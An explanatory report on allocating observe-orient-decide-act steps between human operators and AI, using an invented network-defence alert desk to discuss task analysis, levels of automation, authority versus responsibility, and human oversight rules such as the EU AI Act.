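# Dividing information and decisions between human operators and AI in repeated decision cycles

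## The decision cycle and the terms for dividing it

Many jobs consist of one cycle that a person repeats all day. An air traffic controller looks at the radar picture, works out which aircraft will come too close to each other, chooses an instruction and gives it, then looks again at the picture, which the instruction has changed. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an engagement, work in much the same way, and so do security analysts, who watch a computer network for intruders. A *decision cycle* is a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in which each action changes what the person observes next. An *operator* is the person who works in the cycle or supervises it while it runs.

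AI systems can now carry out some of these steps, and in some settings all of them, so someone has to decide the *allocation*, meaning which steps go to the operator, which to the AI and which to both. The allocation affects more than workload. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Each cycle has *decision needs*, the choices that a person or the AI must make, and each choice has *information needs*, the things a person must know to make it or to check the AI's choice. An operator who stops reading raw data loses some information needs and gains others, such as knowing where the AI tends to go wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such divisions for decades and supplied most of the vocabulary,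 though the best-known name for the cycle came from a fighter pilot.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 jets in Korea, called the decision cycle the *OODA loop*: observe, orient, decide, act. According to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), Boyd noticed that pilots who completed the four steps faster than their opponents gained a decisive advantage, and he spent the next two decades extending the idea from dogfights to strategy.

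In an invented example, a network-defence analyst receives an alert that a payroll clerk's account has logged in from abroad at three in the morning. The analyst observes by reading the alert and pulling up the account's recent history, then orients by interpreting the login in light of what they already know (the clerk rarely travels, and a phishing message went round on Monday). The analyst decides to block the account rather than ring the clerk first, and acts by blocking it. This changes what the analyst observes next, because an intruder who has lost one account will probably try another.

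Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, but he still described the process as a straight sequence in 1989, according to the blog post *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* on Slightly East of New. He did not draw the sketch until June 1995, in his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

Boyd's diagram of the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop is more complex than a ring of four boxes. In the corrected version that Air University issued for *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of the operator's own interaction with the environment. Arrows marked "feed forward" lead from observation to orientation, then to decision, then to action, and feedback arrows run from both decision and action back to observation. Orientation contains five elements that influence one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage,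 previous experiences, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis. Only the new information comes from the current cycle, and the operator brings most of the rest to it.

Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* shows another reason why orientation is at the centre of the sketch. Boyd drew arrows for "implicit guidance and control" from orientation directly to observation and to action. The arrow to observation means that an analyst's beliefs guide where the analyst looks. An analyst who expects stolen passwords will study logins and may never open the records of software updates. The arrow to action bypasses decision, as when an experienced analyst closes a familiar false alarm without deliberating. Boyd also labelled decision a hypothesis and action a test. Blocking the account tests the guess that a thief has the password. If the clerk rings ten minutes later from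 a hotel in Lisbon, the guess was wrong and the next orientation should change.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish researcher on command and control, observed that the figure has so many return paths that it is arguably not a loop at all. *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, published in Small Wars Journal, repeats this point when applying the figure to network defence.

### Speed, and the use that survives the criticism

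Popular versions of Boyd's OODA diagram show only the ring and leave out the other arrows. Boyd is partly responsible, since he never published his findings at length and left mainly lecture slides. INFORMS (2010), the American operations research society, noted that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) explains why that slogan misleads people who want to put AI into the cycle. A faster decision is not necessarily a better one, and a force that rushes through its own steps can act before the moment when acting would help most. Talk of outpacing an opponent's loop also encourages planners to assume that the opponent thinks as they do. The model originally described one pilot fighting another, but when many operators work in loops of different speeds, each depends on the others, and a bad observation in one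 loop spoils decisions elsewhere. The paper's remarks on the technical limits of AI are dated, but these objections do not depend on them.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, accept the OODA loop as a theory of winning and losing but say it lacks the detail needed to design a command system. It omits planning, stopping conditions and delays, which makes speed look like the goal. They build on Brehmer's Dynamic OODA loop, which includes delays.

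White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks the pursuit of speed is already breaking down the decision loop. In what he calls a "predict-act" system, a forecast that passes a preset confidence threshold triggers the action with no human decision in between. The person decides only the conditions under which the machine will act. White counts automated air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome as existing cases. He offers examples rather than measurements, mostly of narrow systems used against fast-moving threats, so they do not establish that decision cycles in general are heading the same way. Still, the person's job does change in these systems, and anyone dividing a cycle needs terms to describe that change.

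The four steps can supply some of those words even for readers who doubt that the shorter loop wins. The essay *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, from Contraptions, recommends treating OODA as a diagramming language whose four elements can describe any particular decision-making system, rather than as one diagram that everybody must copy. Raska does something similar in a table that lists, for each step, what people once did, what machines now help with and what machines may later do alone. Under "decide", for instance, he moves from intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement, to decision aids and simulations, to autonomous choice with limited human oversight.

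It can still mislead at "orient", where Raska lists data fusion and pattern recognition. White describes a fused display, such as the one in an F-35 pilot's helmet, as merging observation with orientation. A reader commenting on White's article objects that a fused picture is only better-curated observation, and that orientation includes judging which anomalies matter and being willing to discard one's own model of events. Judging by Boyd's sketch, the reader seems at least mostly right. The machine has done only part of orienting, so a designer who writes "orient: AI" overstates what it does.

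### The four stages of human factors research

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens provide a second set of terms for describing such functions more precisely. They divide the work that automation can take over into four stages. Information acquisition covers sensing and filtering, information analysis combines the inputs into an assessment, decision selection picks a response, and action execution carries it out. Data fusion clearly belongs to information analysis, and classifying it this way implies nothing about what else an operator contributes.

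| Boyd's step | Human factors stage | Invented alert-triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Collect login records and open the alert |
| Orient | Information analysis | Judge whether the login is theft or travel |
| Decide | Decision selection | Choose to block, close or investigate further |
| Act | Action execution | Block the account |

The terms in each row match closely enough for everyday use. They differ most in the orientation row, because analysis of incoming data leaves out the experience and habits that shape both the search and the response. The analyst's memory of Monday's phishing message may matter more than anything in the alert, but a system that analyses only the alert lacks that memory.

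The term "decision selection" suggests that a person compares options, but several contributors to Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993) doubted that people at work usually do so. Raanan Lipshitz proposed that a decision is better described as acting out an argument for an action than as a choice among alternatives. Jens Rasmussen, in the same book, treated deciding as a dynamic process closely tied to action. If they are right, an AI that offers a ranked list of options adds a new step rather than taking over one that the operator used to perform.

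The last row contains a smaller mismatch. Execution is complete when the account is blocked, but Boyd's "test" also requires someone to look at the result. An allocation can therefore cover all four stages without assigning anyone to do that.

The four stages may also be inaccurate as a description of human psychology. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can conflict with what happens in practice. It is safer to use the stages as names for functions that a person or a machine performs. Used this way, they are enough to record an allocation, but they give no basis for choosing one.

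### Situation awareness

Observing and orienting are supposed to produce *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, described three levels of it: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. In the invented case, the analyst perceives a foreign login on a payroll account, understands that somebody may be using a stolen password that gives access to salary data, and projects that the intruder will try to reach the backup server within the hour.

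A person can reach one level without reaching the next. An analyst may see every alert on the screen but not realize that five of them belong to one intrusion, or may realize this but not know where the intruder will go next. A display that lists more alerts helps only with perception.

Endsley distinguished the state of knowledge from the process of reaching it, which she called situational assessment. The distinction matters when an AI does the assessing, because the AI can complete the process perfectly while the operator still lacks the knowledge. Critics have complained that the concept of situation awareness invites circular reasoning, in which investigators infer from a bad response that the operator had lost awareness, then cite the lost awareness to explain the bad response. Investigators can avoid this by measuring the operator's knowledge separately from the operator's performance.

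### Degree of automation, authority and responsibility

Two systems with "AI in the loop" can differ greatly. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) distinguishes the type of automation, which is the part of human information processing it supports, from its level, which is how much control the machine has. In decision selection, for example, an AI at a low level might suggest several responses to an alert. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the analyst objects in time, and at the highest level it acts without consulting the analyst.

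*Degree of automation* combines the two. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both. An AI that sorts alerts and closes the harmless-looking ones therefore has a higher degree than one that only sorts them. Some systems can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one tool filters all incoming records on its own and does nothing else, while another leaves the records alone but suggests a response to each alert. The first does a lot at an early stage and the second does a little at a late one, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Degree of automation can therefore rank some systems, but it doesn't measure an amount of automation. How a higher degree affects operators has to be tested, and the effects are clearest when the automation fails.

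None of this determines who is answerable for the outcome. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber's review of criticisms of levels of automation included the complaint that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". We therefore need to distinguish *authority*, the power to carry out a step or make a choice, from *responsibility*, which is being answerable for the outcome, whoever had the authority.

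In the invented case, a manager might give the AI authority to close alerts while the analyst remains responsible for any intrusion that gets through. Such splits are common and deliberate. Daniels notes that international bodies and individual states have stressed human control or judgment over military AI so that a human remains liable for a malfunction, such as a targeting error. That person may not be able to prevent the malfunction. An analyst who has only three seconds to use a veto has authority in name only. In White's predict-act systems, authority is exercised earlier, when someone sets the confidence threshold. That person decides every case that will cross it, often without knowing what those cases will be. An allocation should state, for each step, who performs it, who can stop or reverse it, and who answers for it, because these will often be different parties.

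### What repetition adds, and an invented shift

A one-off decision can be judged by itself. The book chapter *How People Make Decisions and Take Action* points out that in a cycle, the operator's choice affects the situation and changes the information available for the next choice, even when the operator decides that all is well and nothing needs doing.

Errors therefore carry over from one cycle to the next. Suppose the analyst mistakes an intruder's file transfers for a nightly backup and tells the system to hide similar alerts. The next five signs of the intrusion never reach the screen, and the lack of alerts seems to confirm the mistake. Even small error rates add up. As an invented example, suppose each cycle has an independent 2 per cent chance of adding a false belief to the analyst's picture, and nothing later removes it. The chance that the picture is still free of false beliefs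 is 98 per cent after one cycle, but only 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent, after 35. Real feedback removes some false beliefs, which is why the feedback shown by the return arrows in Boyd's sketch deserves as much design effort as the forward steps. Automated loops can also trigger each other. White cites the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which he says competing trading algorithms wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, faster than people could intervene.

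An operator's knowledge also goes out of date between checks. An analyst who checks a server once an hour has information that is, on average, half an hour old, and has to project the server's current state from it. Delays like those Brehmer added to the loop widen the gap between what the operator knows and the current state, because an action takes time to show its effect and the operator may act again before seeing it.

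An example shift with invented numbers illustrates these points. The network-defence analyst works 8 hours, or 480 minutes, and receives 200 alerts, of which 20 are real intrusions. Without help, each alert takes 4 minutes, so reviewing all 200 would take 800 minutes, 320 more than the analyst has. The analyst reaches 120 alerts and leaves 80 unread. If the real intrusions are spread evenly and the analyst takes alerts in order of arrival, the analyst reviews 12 of the 20 intrusions and doesn't reach the other 8, even if every judgment is correct.

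The queue causes problems well before the end of the shift. With the same invented figures and evenly spaced arrivals, an alert comes in every 2.4 minutes, so the hundredth arrives at minute 240. The analyst finishes it at minute 400. By then the evidence is 160 minutes old, and an intruder has had that long to change what the next alert will look like. Cutting the time per alert to 2.4 minutes would clear the queue, but with an unknown increase in mistakes. Otherwise an AI system has to take over part of the work, and the analyst will know less about that part.

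## List the decisions in the cycle and the information each one needs

Before giving part of the alert queue to an AI, a designer needs a list of the decisions the analyst makes today and the information each one requires. Without it, the designer can't tell which information needs a new allocation would remove and which would remain. The list therefore describes the cycle without an AI, and the designer adds any needs created by the AI's presence later.

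Two established methods can produce such a record. Goal-directed task analysis starts from the operators' goals, and cognitive work analysis starts from the constraints of the work, such as what the equipment can do and which purposes it serves.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), a handbook of methods for studying how experts think at work, includes Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's instructions for goal-directed task analysis. The method breaks a job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. The information is sorted by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The method leaves out the order of the steps and the tools, because both can change with the equipment. For example, a pilot navigates very differently in an automated cockpit but still has to know how far the aircraft is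 off course.

The interviewers first read manuals and job descriptions to learn the vocabulary. Jones and Endsley recommend that two interviewers then see one expert at a time, for at most two hours, so that one can check the notes while the other keeps asking questions. From the notes, the interviewers draft one overall goal, usually three to six main goals, and their subgoals. They add the decisions and information needs, show experts one part of the draft at a time (the whole chart tends to overwhelm people), and revise it before the next session. A job can easily take 3 to 10 sessions. At the end, a larger group of experts looks for gaps. The interviewers also watch real or simulated work to check that every action and search for information traces back to something in the draft.

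Published accounts give little detail on how to turn notes into a chart. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a professional forum thread, Dulude (2024) asked practitioners how they did it. Endsley replied that her team usually drafts the goal structure after the first interview, then uses the gaps in the draft to decide what to ask next. Different experts focus on different goals, so the chart fills in unevenly.

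Jones and Endsley do not normally accept a yes-or-no question as a decision, because a decision in their sense requires the operator to combine several pieces of information. People would naturally word all three choices in the invented triage case as yes-or-no questions, so each has to be reworded. "Is the alert real?" becomes "What activity produced this alert?" "Should I isolate the machine?", meaning cut it off from the network, becomes "What would isolation stop, and what would it interrupt?" "Should I escalate the case?" becomes "Who should handle this, and how soon?" The analyst still makes the same yes-or-no choices, but the open questions show what each choice depends on.

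Experts often answer with raw data, so the interviewer asks why they need it. An analyst who says "the country of the login" wants to compare it with where the clerk should be, which is a need at the level of understanding. Other experts start at too high a level ("I need to know how bad it is"), and the interviewer asks what they would look at to find out.

*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) is an example of such an analysis, based on interviews with eight experienced river pilots about docking at one difficult wharf in Trois-Rivières, Quebec. It identified 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 information needs, of which 80 were for perception, 26 for understanding and 10 for projection. The pilots used two different manoeuvres when coming downstream, but their goals and information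 needs were similar. This is some support for organizing the analysis by goals rather than by procedure, though eight pilots at one wharf are weak evidence.

The method is also less exact than its charts make it look. Nasser-Dine (2021), in *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, reviewed 87 studies and found no complete, explicit procedure for carrying it out. He gives examples of needs that researchers put at the wrong level, such as "projected time in airspace", which they listed under understanding although it is a projection. He thinks such errors matter because each level calls for a different remedy, such as a better alert for someone who failed to notice something or a predictive display for someone who failed to anticipate what would happen. Jones and Endsley, by contrast, treat the levels mainly as an aid to thinking. Their approach seems right for a first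 list, because recording every need matters more than assigning it the correct level, which a designer can fix later.

### Cognitive work analysis

Goal-directed task analysis depends on experts who already do the job and can describe what they are trying to achieve. Cognitive work analysis, begun by Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, depends much less on such experts. Its first phase maps the system people work on, regardless of the tasks they are doing with it.

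The map has five levels. For the invented company, the top level holds its purposes, which are to pay staff on time and keep salary data private. The second level holds the priorities and laws that limit how the company can pursue those purposes. The conflict between containing an intruder and keeping payroll running belongs here. The third level holds general functions such as checking identities, paying salaries and making backups. The fourth holds the capabilities of each piece of equipment, and the fifth holds its location and wiring. A reader can follow the links between levels up to find out why something exists and down to find out how it works.

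Suppose the map shows that the payroll server and the backup server accept the same administrator password. No analyst mentioned this in an interview, because no intruder has used it yet. But an intruder on the payroll server could use it to reach the backup server, so it belongs among the information needs.

Reitsma, Van Paassen and Mulder (2019), in *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System*, explain why such maps help with surprises. Task descriptions work well in stable conditions, but nobody can write a checklist for every situation. When something unforeseen happens, operators have to work out new tasks from the features of the work itself. This objection applies only partly to goal-directed task analysis, which doesn't prescribe steps but still takes its goals from people describing the work as they know it.

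Cognitive work analysis is the better choice when there is no existing job to study. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* describes a technique with roots in Rasmussen's work, intended for new kinds of process control plant that have no close predecessor. Cognitive work analysis also suits work where the most damaging events are ones nobody has seen before. Its interviews, document reviews and observations take so long that Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013), in *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, looked for a way to reuse an analysis in a second domain. Where experienced operators are available and their goals are settled, as on most alert desks, goal-directed task analysis will probably give a usable list sooner.

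This advice is based on argument, not on a trial of the two methods. Reitsma and colleagues compared two constraint-based methods for a system that supports decisions in flight. *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (2010) compares cognitive work analysis with a method that divides tasks into smaller tasks, using helicopter mission-planning software as the case. Neither comparison includes goal-directed task analysis. A sensible compromise for the invented company is to interview the analysts about the whole job and map only payroll and backup, the systems where an intrusion would do most harm.

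### The needs of the unaided analyst

A team doing this for a real alert desk could start from published studies of analysts. For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organizations in the US Department of Defense and industry. D'Amico and Whitley (2008) report the goals, types of decision and data sources of such analysts in *The real work of computer network defense analysts*. The table below is invented for illustration and doesn't reproduce their results.

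Jones and Endsley give no rule for how fresh each piece of information must be. In a repeated cycle the designer has to add one, because the analyst's knowledge goes out of date between checks. The designer can calculate how old an item may be from how often it changes and what chance of using outdated information is acceptable. If changes come at random and on average *T* minutes apart, the chance that a reading *t* minutes old is out of date is 1 − e^(−t/T). Someone who accepts a chance *p* of using outdated information can use readings up to −T × ln(1 − p) minutes old, which is close to *p* times *T* when *p* is small.

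Every figure in the table is invented. Each cycle covers one alert and takes the analyst 4 minutes. The maximum acceptable ages assume a 5 per cent chance that the information is out of date.

| Decision | Level | What the analyst needs to know | Greatest acceptable age | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activity produced this alert? | Perceive | What the account has done since the login | 2 minutes | Once in 10 cycles |
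| | Understand | How far this departs from the clerk's usual work and travel plans | 1 working day | Once in 20 working days |
| | Project | What should appear next if this is theft, and what if it is travel | 2 minutes | Once in 10 cycles |
| What would isolation stop, and what would it interrupt? | Perceive | Which connections the machine has open | 1 minute | Once in 5 cycles |
| | Understand | Which services depend on the machine at this hour | 12 minutes | Twice a shift |
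| | Project | Where an intruder could get to within 30 minutes, and what work would stop | 1 minute | Once in 5 cycles |
| Who should handle this, and how soon? | Perceive | Other open alerts on the same account or machine | 2 minutes | Once in 10 cycles |
| | Perceive | Who on the senior team is free | 6 minutes | Four times a shift |
| | Understand | Whether the alerts belong to one intrusion | 2 minutes | Once in 10 cycles |
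| | Project | How far the intrusion will spread before the senior team can start | 1 minute | Once in 5 cycles |

A projection goes out of date as soon as its fastest-changing input does, so the projections about spread have the same limit as the open connections. On these invented figures, an analyst who checks the connections at the start of an alert and isolates the machine 4 minutes later has an 18 per cent chance of acting on an outdated picture, and should check again just before acting. The delay in the queue is far worse. The evidence for the hundredth alert in the invented shift is 160 minutes old, and the chance that the account has done something new in that time is about 98 per cent.

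The 5 per cent figure is a choice and can differ between rows. A designer would want a smaller figure for a step that is hard to undo, such as isolating a machine during the payroll run.

### How the list goes wrong

When listing the information a decision needs, it is easy to copy down what the present screens show. Haffaci and colleagues, for example, list the electronic chart display among the needs for deciding where a ship should begin its turn. The display is a device, and the pilot presumably needs something it shows, such as the ship's position relative to the basin. For making the turn itself, they do list position, speed, wind and current. Signs of this mistake are a product or screen name in the list, or an item that would stop making sense if the company bought different software. A list made from screens will also leave out whatever operators learn in other ways. Hoffman describes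 a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see.

The same habit can lead designers to list controls instead of the knowledge people need. *Complex Cognition* (2026) collected 1,048 requirements from 230 papers on visual analytics, software for exploring data through interactive displays. About 56 per cent concerned simple interaction, such as filtering data or adjusting the view. Those requirements may all be reasonable, but they don't specify what anyone has to find out.

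Other lists include everything the analyst might want to know. Goal-directed task analysis can encourage this because it records what people "would ideally like to know", whether or not any system can supply it. If each item takes 12 seconds to read (another invented figure), 20 items use up the whole 4 minutes. The designer can check each item by asking whether any of its possible values would change the analyst's choice. If none would, the item doesn't belong under that decision. An item that only one expert uses may still belong there. Jones and Endsley warn against deleting it because the other experts may never have met the situation in which it matters.

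Rare events get left off the list because interviewers ask about a normal day. Watching the work won't reliably reveal them either. If a type of intrusion appears once in 1,000 alerts, someone observing a hypothetical shift of 120 alerts has only an 11 per cent chance of seeing one. Hoffman reports that experts repeatedly reveal more when asked about specific experiences than about their typical reasoning, and his handbook suggests asking about times when their judgment conflicted with what the equipment indicated. Designers can find omissions by checking the records of past incidents for anything people searched for that isn't on the list. Attacks that have never happened have no records, so the map of the work is more useful for those.

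The last fault is mistaking what operators say they want for what the decision requires. It is the hardest to notice because the people making the requests are the experts. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that their pilots worked from memory and from knowledge they could put into words, and that the pandemic prevented direct observation. The sign of this fault is a mismatch between request and behaviour, as when an analyst asks for a risk score on every alert but then decides from the account's history without looking at the score. Observation can also mislead, since someone may take in a number at a glance, so it helps to have analysts think aloud. A stricter check is to give them recorded cases with the item removed. If their choices get worse, the decision requires the item. If nothing changes over a good range of cases, including difficult ones, the item was probably a preference.

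## Decide who observes, orients, decides and acts

The oldest way to divide functions between people and machines is to give each function to whichever does it better. In 1951 a committee under the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did better in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

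Parts of the human column are out of date, since AI systems now find faint patterns in login records and search more data than any person could remember. But updating the entries wouldn't fix the method. An AI could store Monday's phishing message as well as the analyst remembers it, but only if somebody gave it the message. The list also treats every function separately, so the operator can end up with leftover tasks that don't make a good job. Fitts's committee recognized part of this problem and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

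### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000 and applies it to blocking the payroll clerk's account.

| Level | What the computer does | Invented triage case |
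|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The analyst works out the response alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every response the software allows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists blocking, ringing the clerk and waiting |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends blocking |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | Blocks after the analyst clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator objects in time | Blocks after 60 seconds without a veto |
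| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Blocks and displays a notice |
| 8 | Acts and informs only if asked | Blocks and records it in a log |
| 9 | Acts and informs if the computer so decides | Blocks and displays a notice only in some cases |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the operator | Blocks with no notice and no means of intervening |

The steps on this scale are far from equal. If the analyst is away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the system blocks the account, because no response counts as consent rather than refusal. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the analyst afterwards.

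A single number is also a poor description of a system that does a lot at one stage and nothing at another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore have the designer propose a separate level for each of their four stages and ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, reliance on the machine and manual skill. If those effects look acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and adjusts the level accordingly. The designer then repeats the procedure.

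Two actions at the same stage can warrant different levels if errors in one do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of the AI's decisions to act are wrong. Wrongly blocking the clerk's account wastes 15 minutes of staff time, and wrongly isolating the payroll server wastes 200 hours. On average, each decision to block the account then wastes 18 seconds, and each decision to isolate the server wastes 4 hours. A 2-minute human check of each account block takes more time than it could save, even if it catches every error. The same check before isolating the server saves time overall if it catches more than one error in 120. This calculation leaves out intrusions that the AI fails to act on, which need their own estimate.

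Parasuraman and colleagues advise against high levels of decision automation where conditions change and errors are dangerous. They give no formula for weighing workload against awareness or reliability, so two careful designers could follow their procedure and choose different levels. The procedure mainly makes designers state how they expect each choice to affect the operator, and someone can later test those predictions.

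### Allocation in a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally reviews how a plant's designers allocate functions. Under its guide for reviewers, NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the designers should identify the functions needed for safety before they assign each one to personnel, automation or a combination. They should document their reasons, then analyze the tasks that the allocation requires people to do.

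This guide requires designers to count monitoring the automation, and taking control if it fails, as part of the personnel's work. They must also describe the personnel's combined role across all functions. An alert desk could adopt both rules with little effort. A plan that has the AI collect logs, sort alerts and close them looks complete when each function is considered separately, but the combined description would show one analyst supervising three automated processes while investigating the hardest cases.

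NUREG-0711 is a standard for checking a design process, so it leaves the choice of allocation method to the designers, who can produce a bad allocation even if they document it well.

### The objection that work does not come in pieces

Sidney Dekker and David Woods's *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) rejects the idea behind Fitts's list, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". The paper argues that a machine changes the work and what people are good and bad at, often in ways nobody predicted, rather than simply replacing a human weakness. Suppose the invented company gives alert sorting to an AI. The analyst now has to notice when a software update has changed the AI's behaviour, and explain the AI's choices to a manager. The company could not have assigned these new tasks by comparing how well the analyst and the AI sort alerts.

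Dekker and Woods would ask how people and automation can work together instead of who does what. The automation should make it easy to see what it is doing and what it will do next, and the operator should be able to redirect it without switching it off. On the alert desk, the analyst might tell the AI to treat every payroll alert as high-risk until the salaries have gone out. A display of levels 1 to 10 has no obvious place for that instruction, because the instruction changes how the AI will handle a whole group of future cases.

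Parasuraman and colleagues agree that automation changes human activity, which is why they put its effects on the operator first. Dekker and Woods disagree with them about whether a designer can anticipate those effects well enough by choosing stages and levels. Dekker and Woods seem right that a chart of levels predicts few of the new tasks. But someone still has to decide whether the AI may isolate the payroll server at three in the morning, and good cooperation doesn't settle that. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), offer a more usable position. They require that each party can perform its functions individually and as a set, that the teamwork needed is reasonable, and that the allocation suits the way the work unfolds over time. A designer can draft an allocation by stage and level and reject it if it fails those requirements.

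### Authority for the AI, responsibility for the analyst

If the automation has authority to carry out a function but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person no longer performs the function but takes on the new task of monitoring the automation. In *Measuring Human–Automation Function Allocation* (2014), Pritchett, So Young Kim and Feigh include such mismatches between authority and responsibility among the things a designer should measure. In *Modeling Human–Automation Function Allocation*, published the same year, they simulate the work of flying an airliner's approach, including monitoring and other teamwork as well as the flying itself. With such a simulation, a designer can compare the total work under different allocations before anyone builds the system.

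Automation saves time partly because somebody has agreed not to check all of its work. Suppose the AI at the invented alert desk closes 150 low-risk alerts and the analyst answers for any intrusion among them. If the analyst took that responsibility literally and reread every alert at 4 minutes each, it would take 600 minutes, longer than the whole shift. A 1-minute glance at each would take 150 minutes and might miss anything that the AI also missed.

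The company could give the analyst enough time, information and power to stop the AI. It could also make the manager who approved the AI's closing rule answerable for the alerts closed under it, leaving the analyst responsible for the audits. Or it could withdraw the AI's authority. Leaving the mismatch in place is the worst choice, because the analyst gets blamed for an error they have no practical way to prevent.

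*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026) reports that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A commander can therefore be responsible for a targeting decision even when software has selected the candidate targets and arranged them for approval. The services and the commander decide how much monitoring that responsibility requires.

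### Two loops, in series or in parallel

Monitoring is easier to plan if the AI has its own decision cycle on the diagram. Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, draws a machine OODA loop in the same form as Boyd's. Its orientation contains chip architecture, an operating system and machine intelligence in place of a person's heritage, culture and experience. She also proposes adding models of the human operator so the machine can predict what the operator will do or need. The human and machine loops can connect in different ways.

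Blaha calls loops integrated when they run in series, so that the output of one is the input of the other. The AI collects and interprets login records, and the analyst observes the result on a screen. Blaha gives cyber security as a case where people see the world only through machines. She wants the operator to see the machine's decisions as well as its actions, since an analyst who sees only a shorter queue can't tell what the AI removed from it. The AI also needs information from the analyst. If the clerk calls from Lisbon and the analyst doesn't enter this in the system, the AI continues to treat the login as theft. Blaha therefore says that the machine, like the human, can fall out of the loop.

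In Blaha's concurrent loops, the person and the machine each observe, orient, decide and act in parallel, and exchange messages. The receiver treats each message as another observation and may not read it at once. This suits an unmanned aircraft that temporarily loses contact with its operator, or a desk where the analyst investigates one intrusion while the AI watches the rest of the network. She notes that integrated loops stop if one party is absent, unless the designer lets them switch to running in parallel, for example during a shift change. The machine then works without any information that only a person would have given it.

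The choice affects which errors get through. Suppose the AI passes on 95 per cent of real intrusions and the analyst recognizes 90 per cent of those seen (both figures are invented). In series, they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If both examine every alert in parallel and either can raise the alarm, they miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, and catch 99.5 per cent. This assumes their errors are independent. If the analyst also misses every intrusion that the AI misses, the parallel figure drops to 95 per cent. In parallel, both sets of false alarms also reach the desk, and the analyst doesn't have time to read all 200 alerts in full.

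An audit is a parallel loop that a company can run on a sample, provided the auditor goes back to the original records. An auditor who reads only the AI's summary is still working in series. Blaha's paper is a conceptual proposal without an experiment, so it can help a designer see these paths but gives no evidence about which arrangement performs better.

### Decisions that rules reserve for people

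The law sometimes limits how designers can allocate these roles. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and border control as high-risk. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

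For most systems, this lets people intervene but doesn't reserve any particular decision for them. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

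These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

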